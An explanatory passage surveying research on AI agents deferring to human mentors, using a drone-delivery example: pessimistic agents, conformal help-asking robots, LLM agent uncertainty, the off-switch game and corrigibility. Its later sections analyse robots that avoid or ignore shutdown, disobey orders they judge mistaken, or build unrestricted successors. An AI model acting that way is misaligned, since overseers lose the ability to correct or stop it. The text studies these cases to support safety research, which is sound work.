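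If the pilot recognises each kind of season with probability q and the company follows the advice, a flight is worth 4.16 + 3.28q on average. The advice adds 1.11 to the average at q = 0.9 and nothing at about q = 0.56. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because a pilot who always answered "good season" would be right in four seasons out of five, but following that advice would lower the average to 5.6.

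### When a mistake ends the flights

The company could also find out about the season by flying the short route and watching for losses. Whether this is sensible depends on what happens after a loss. The table gives the expected earnings over ten flights:

| | Company replaces lost drones | First loss ends the flights |
|---|---|---|
| Always sheltered | 60 | 60 |
| Short until the first loss | 62 | 53 |
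| Ask the pilot first | 74 | 69 |

In the first column, the company switches to the sheltered route after a loss. In the second, a loss leaves it with no drone, so it can't use the most informative result. Trying the short route gains 2 in the first case and loses 7 in the second.

The pilot's advice is worth about 9 when a loss ends the flights and about 12 when the company replaces its drones, because the company can then profit more from a good season. Irreversibility still favours asking because it makes the alternative, flying to learn about the season, worse for a company that cannot replace its drones and so must rely on the pilot.

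A loss is also more expensive when more flights remain. A loss on the first of ten flights would cost the company the nine later flights, which are worth a total of 54 on the sheltered route. This lowers the break-even loss rate for the first flight from 3.64% to 4/(110 + 54), or 2.4%.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that combines Bayesian learning, worst-case planning and requests for help. The agent gives each of its world models a prior probability and updates these probabilities as it learns. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, and follows the policy with the best worst-case outcome across the selected models.

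A drone that starts with probabilities of 80% and 20% must consider both models when β = 95%, so it takes the sheltered route. When β = 75%, it considers only the 2% model and takes the short route.

An agent this cautious might never learn that a season is good, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. At each step, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the mentor's result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The drone would often draw the 2% model, in which a mentor who takes the short route earns 1.8 more per flight than the drone's own policy. After 15 safe flights by the mentor, the 2% model would have a probability above 95%, and the drone would take the short route by itself.

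Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never itself cause an event that has not happened before. The designers do not have to describe the event, but it must belong to a class of limited complexity that they chose when setting up the agent's models.

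The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and the calculation is intractable in general. The assumption is the bigger worry for a drone company. If the true loss rate is 5%, the agent can become almost certain of the 2% model, as the ordinary Bayesian policy did. A 95% pessimistic agent would then ignore every other model and take the short route.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

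In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One of an agent's two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result here without help or prior knowledge. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming the agent can recover from any mistake.

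Their agent can ask a mentor what to do at any step. It also relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the agent copies the mentor's action from an earlier state s′ in a new state s, the result may be worse than asking again, but the difference is at most

L × distance between s and s′,

where L is a constant. An action that was safe in a 6 metre per second wind, for example, should be nearly as safe at 6.1.

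At each step, a standard learning algorithm suggests an action. The agent looks for an earlier state within a distance ε of the current one where the mentor chose the same action. If it finds one, it takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it queries the mentor and stores the answer. It also occasionally queries the mentor at random to improve the learning algorithm's suggestions.

Requests become rarer because each answer covers a small region around the state in which the agent asked. If all states lie within a bounded range, a limited number of such regions covers them. The number of requests in T steps and the total reward lost compared with the mentor both grow roughly as

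T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of quantities that describe a state. Both therefore shrink as a share of T, although they may shrink very slowly. Leaving out constants, the share after a million steps is 3% when n = 1 and 53% when n = 10. A drone's position, speed, battery and wind already come to about ten quantities. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of requests considerably.

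The guarantee also requires the agent to observe the whole state and measure distances perfectly. It does not hold if the drone's rotors come from a faulty batch, because the drone cannot observe the fault. The drone would then copy last year's answer without asking for help.

### An imagined loss

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has been receiving high rewards, any new plan that might lead to −L looks bad because it offers little extra gain. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below.

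If the agent gives probability q to receiving −L from now on, its predicted value is at most

1 − (L + 1)q.

With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger a handover. The agent also hands over at random with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. These random handovers let it learn from the mentors without exploring on its own.

The agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. It also never causes an event with a simple enough description until a mentor has. A description's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that recognises the event, and each extra bit of length doubles the L required.

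The expected number of safety handovers is also limited, but the limit is high, at about 1.4 million steps when L = 999, the discount factor is 0.99 and the true environment has a prior probability of one in a million.

The prior covers every computable environment, so it is much less likely to omit the true one than a list of two loss rates is. However, no computer can do the calculation exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent avoids good novelties along with bad ones, and that it might build a successor without the same restriction, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

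### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction gives a practical rule for asking, with a weaker guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots whose next step comes from a language model. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
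3. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The software sets the threshold using about 400 practice scenarios in which someone has marked the correct option. For a target success rate of 85%, it chooses a threshold that the correct option passes in slightly more than 85% of those scenarios. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and both a plastic and a metal bowl pass, it asks which one.

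For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each practice sequence by the lowest confidence it gave to any correct step. It scores whole sequences because the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later, so the steps are not independent samples.

The robot is guaranteed to complete at least the target share of new scenarios, provided they come from the same source as the practice ones. The guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials with PaLM 2 as its language model and would have asked in 86% with the older GPT-3.5.

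The guarantee does not cover mistakes by the person, objects the robot fails to recognise, or actions it cannot carry out. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee is also an average over scenarios, so a drone could meet an 80% target by choosing correctly in every good season and wrongly in every bad one.

In a food-sorting test, the robot made correct plans in 76% of trials, compared with a target of 75% and a rate of 41% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces these requests by fine-tuning the language model so that fewer options pass the threshold.

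### Language-model agents over many steps

KnowNo chooses among a few options described in words. Newer robot models turn images and instructions directly into movements, and a failure may develop gradually over many small errors. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a small network to predict from a robot model's uncertainty when it needs help. One version learned from steps that an expert had labelled, and another only from whether each attempt succeeded. They compared both with a conformal threshold on the uncertainty:

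| Share of steps with a request for help | Failed attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | 11.8% | 3.1% |
| Trained on labelled steps | 47.2% | 4.7% |
| Trained on outcomes only | 10.5% | 0.8% |

The version with labelled steps asked four times as often as the threshold version in failed attempts, but only slightly more often in successful ones. However, labelling takes experts' time, and their judgements about whether an action helped are subjective.

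Software agents that plan, search and use tools have a similar problem. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

Combining all the steps also hid overconfidence late in a task. For example, if an agent always reports 70% confidence but succeeds 80% of the time early on and 60% later, it can look perfectly calibrated on average. A rule to ask for help when confidence falls below 65% would never take effect, even though the agent needs help in the later steps.

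Accurate confidence in each step is not enough to judge the reliability of a whole task, because the chance of at least one error also depends on whether errors tend to occur together. Lin and colleagues therefore argue for estimating the whole task's reliability while it is still under way.

They also argue that the decision to intervene should depend on whether intervening would change the outcome, which agrees with the rule for deferral. For example, an agent may correctly predict that it will fail because a website is offline, but handing the decision to a person will help little if that person cannot restore the website.

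### The off-switch game

The pilot in the drone example knows more about the world than the policy does. A person may also know more about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how uncertainty about human preferences can give a robot a reason to leave its off switch working.

The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The action has a value U to the person, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot wants to maximise the person's value but does not know U. A rational person allows the action only when U is positive. Compared with the robot's best choice on its own, waiting gains the smaller of two amounts:

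- the probability that U is positive times its average value in that case
- the probability that U is negative times the average loss in that case.

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. The same calculation applies to the drone if the sheltered route takes the place of switching off. The short route is 1.8 better with a probability of 80% and 9.2 worse with a probability of 20%. Multiplied by their probabilities, these amounts are 1.44 and 1.84. Waiting gains the smaller amount, 1.44, which is also what the pilot's advice is worth.

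A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the person might decide wrongly. The paper's example is a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger, which should not offer the child an off switch. For people who sometimes err, the paper sets the probability of allowing the action at

1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 2, the person allows the short route 71% of the time in a good season and 1% in a bad one, and waiting gains 1.01. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting loses 0.20.

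Later work tested how far this result extends. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that with imperfectly rational people, uncertainty is necessary, but not always sufficient, for the robot to leave the switch alone. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot that has information the person lacks sometimes avoids shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, and introducing limited communication can make the robot defer less.

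### When the model of human preferences is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the robot's reason to defer depends on the model it uses to interpret instructions. In one example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

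A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so the person's instructions don't change its choice. When θ is 1, which happens with 5% of all robots, that action causes a loss of 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, more than the other cases make up for. A shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to follow it.

If the programmers instead make obedience to shutdown a fixed rule, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. The average is then 0.9. However, a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the instruction works if it can. Carey concludes that the theorems about deferral are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

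Uncertainty gives a reason to ask a person only if it includes the actual error. The robot in this example is uncertain about θ but not about the formula that contains it. The drone company had the same problem with loss rates of 2% and 12% when the true rate was 5%.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a milder case, in which the robot's model leaves out something people care about. The simulated robot learned a person's preferences from their orders and disobeyed an order that seemed to be a mistake. It did better than a robot that always obeyed when the person made mistakes and the model was right.

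When the model left out relevant features, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still did better than if it had always obeyed. For example, a dispatcher might order a drone to take the sheltered route because the short one passes over a crowded festival. A policy that accounts only for parcels and lost drones would treat that order as a mistake.

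Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone lead to the same action as the order. With one simple method of inference, the two actions should nearly always match if the model is right. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

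### When the person is slow, biased or overloaded

The experiments on requests for help provide little evidence about how well people answer them. Ren and colleagues assumed that the person always helps faithfully, and they simulated the person's preferences in the food-sorting test. The theorems assume a mentor who replies before the next action. Real people are less dependable, and the drone's payoffs give a rough idea of how much harm that could do.

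A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 900 metres in the minute a person spends looking at the screen. A human decision is therefore a poor defence against a sudden gust, and the drone needs an automatic fallback until the answer arrives. Questions about the season can wait for an answer, but advice for a single flight is not worth having if the delay costs more than 1.44.

People may also accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Suppose the pilot always knows the season but half the time approves the screen's suggestion automatically. A flight is then worth 6.52 if the screen suggests the short route and 6.72 if it suggests the sheltered route. If the pilot approves automatically more than 78% of the time, asking while suggesting the short route is worse than always taking the sheltered route, whereas asking while suggesting the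 sheltered route is never worse, however often the pilot approves automatically.

Asking the pilot to choose a route without first suggesting one may be better still. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor watching an agent may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. Their agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent only need the mentor to know something safe to do.

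The person may also make the same errors as the policy. Suppose the pilot and the forecast each miss 20% of bad seasons. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4% of bad seasons, but if the pilot relies on the forecast, both miss the same 20% and their agreement provides no extra assurance. A policy that hands over the decision when its ensemble disagrees may also fail to do so when it should, because the disagreement can vanish while the ensemble's error grows.

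Asking a person too many questions can make their answers worse. Suppose one pilot advises drones in many cities, each with its own season. The pilot is right 90% of the time when asked about ten flights a day, but only 70% of the time when asked about twenty. The advice is worth 11.1 a day with ten flights and 9.1 with twenty, so the company would do better to ask only about the ten flights where advice is worth most.

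Uncertain human advice can still be useful, at least during training. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), people told a learning agent which states seemed good or bad. The method divides each opinion into belief b, disbelief and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and converts it into a probability of b + au, where a is the probability without any advice. This guidance substantially improved learning even when the advisers were unsure.

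Dagenais and David suggest that early, uncertain advice may be worth more than late, certain advice. This is true for the drone company if a loss ends its flights. A pilot who is right 80% of the time is worth about 4 before the first of ten flights, while one who is always right is worth only 1.44 before the last flight.
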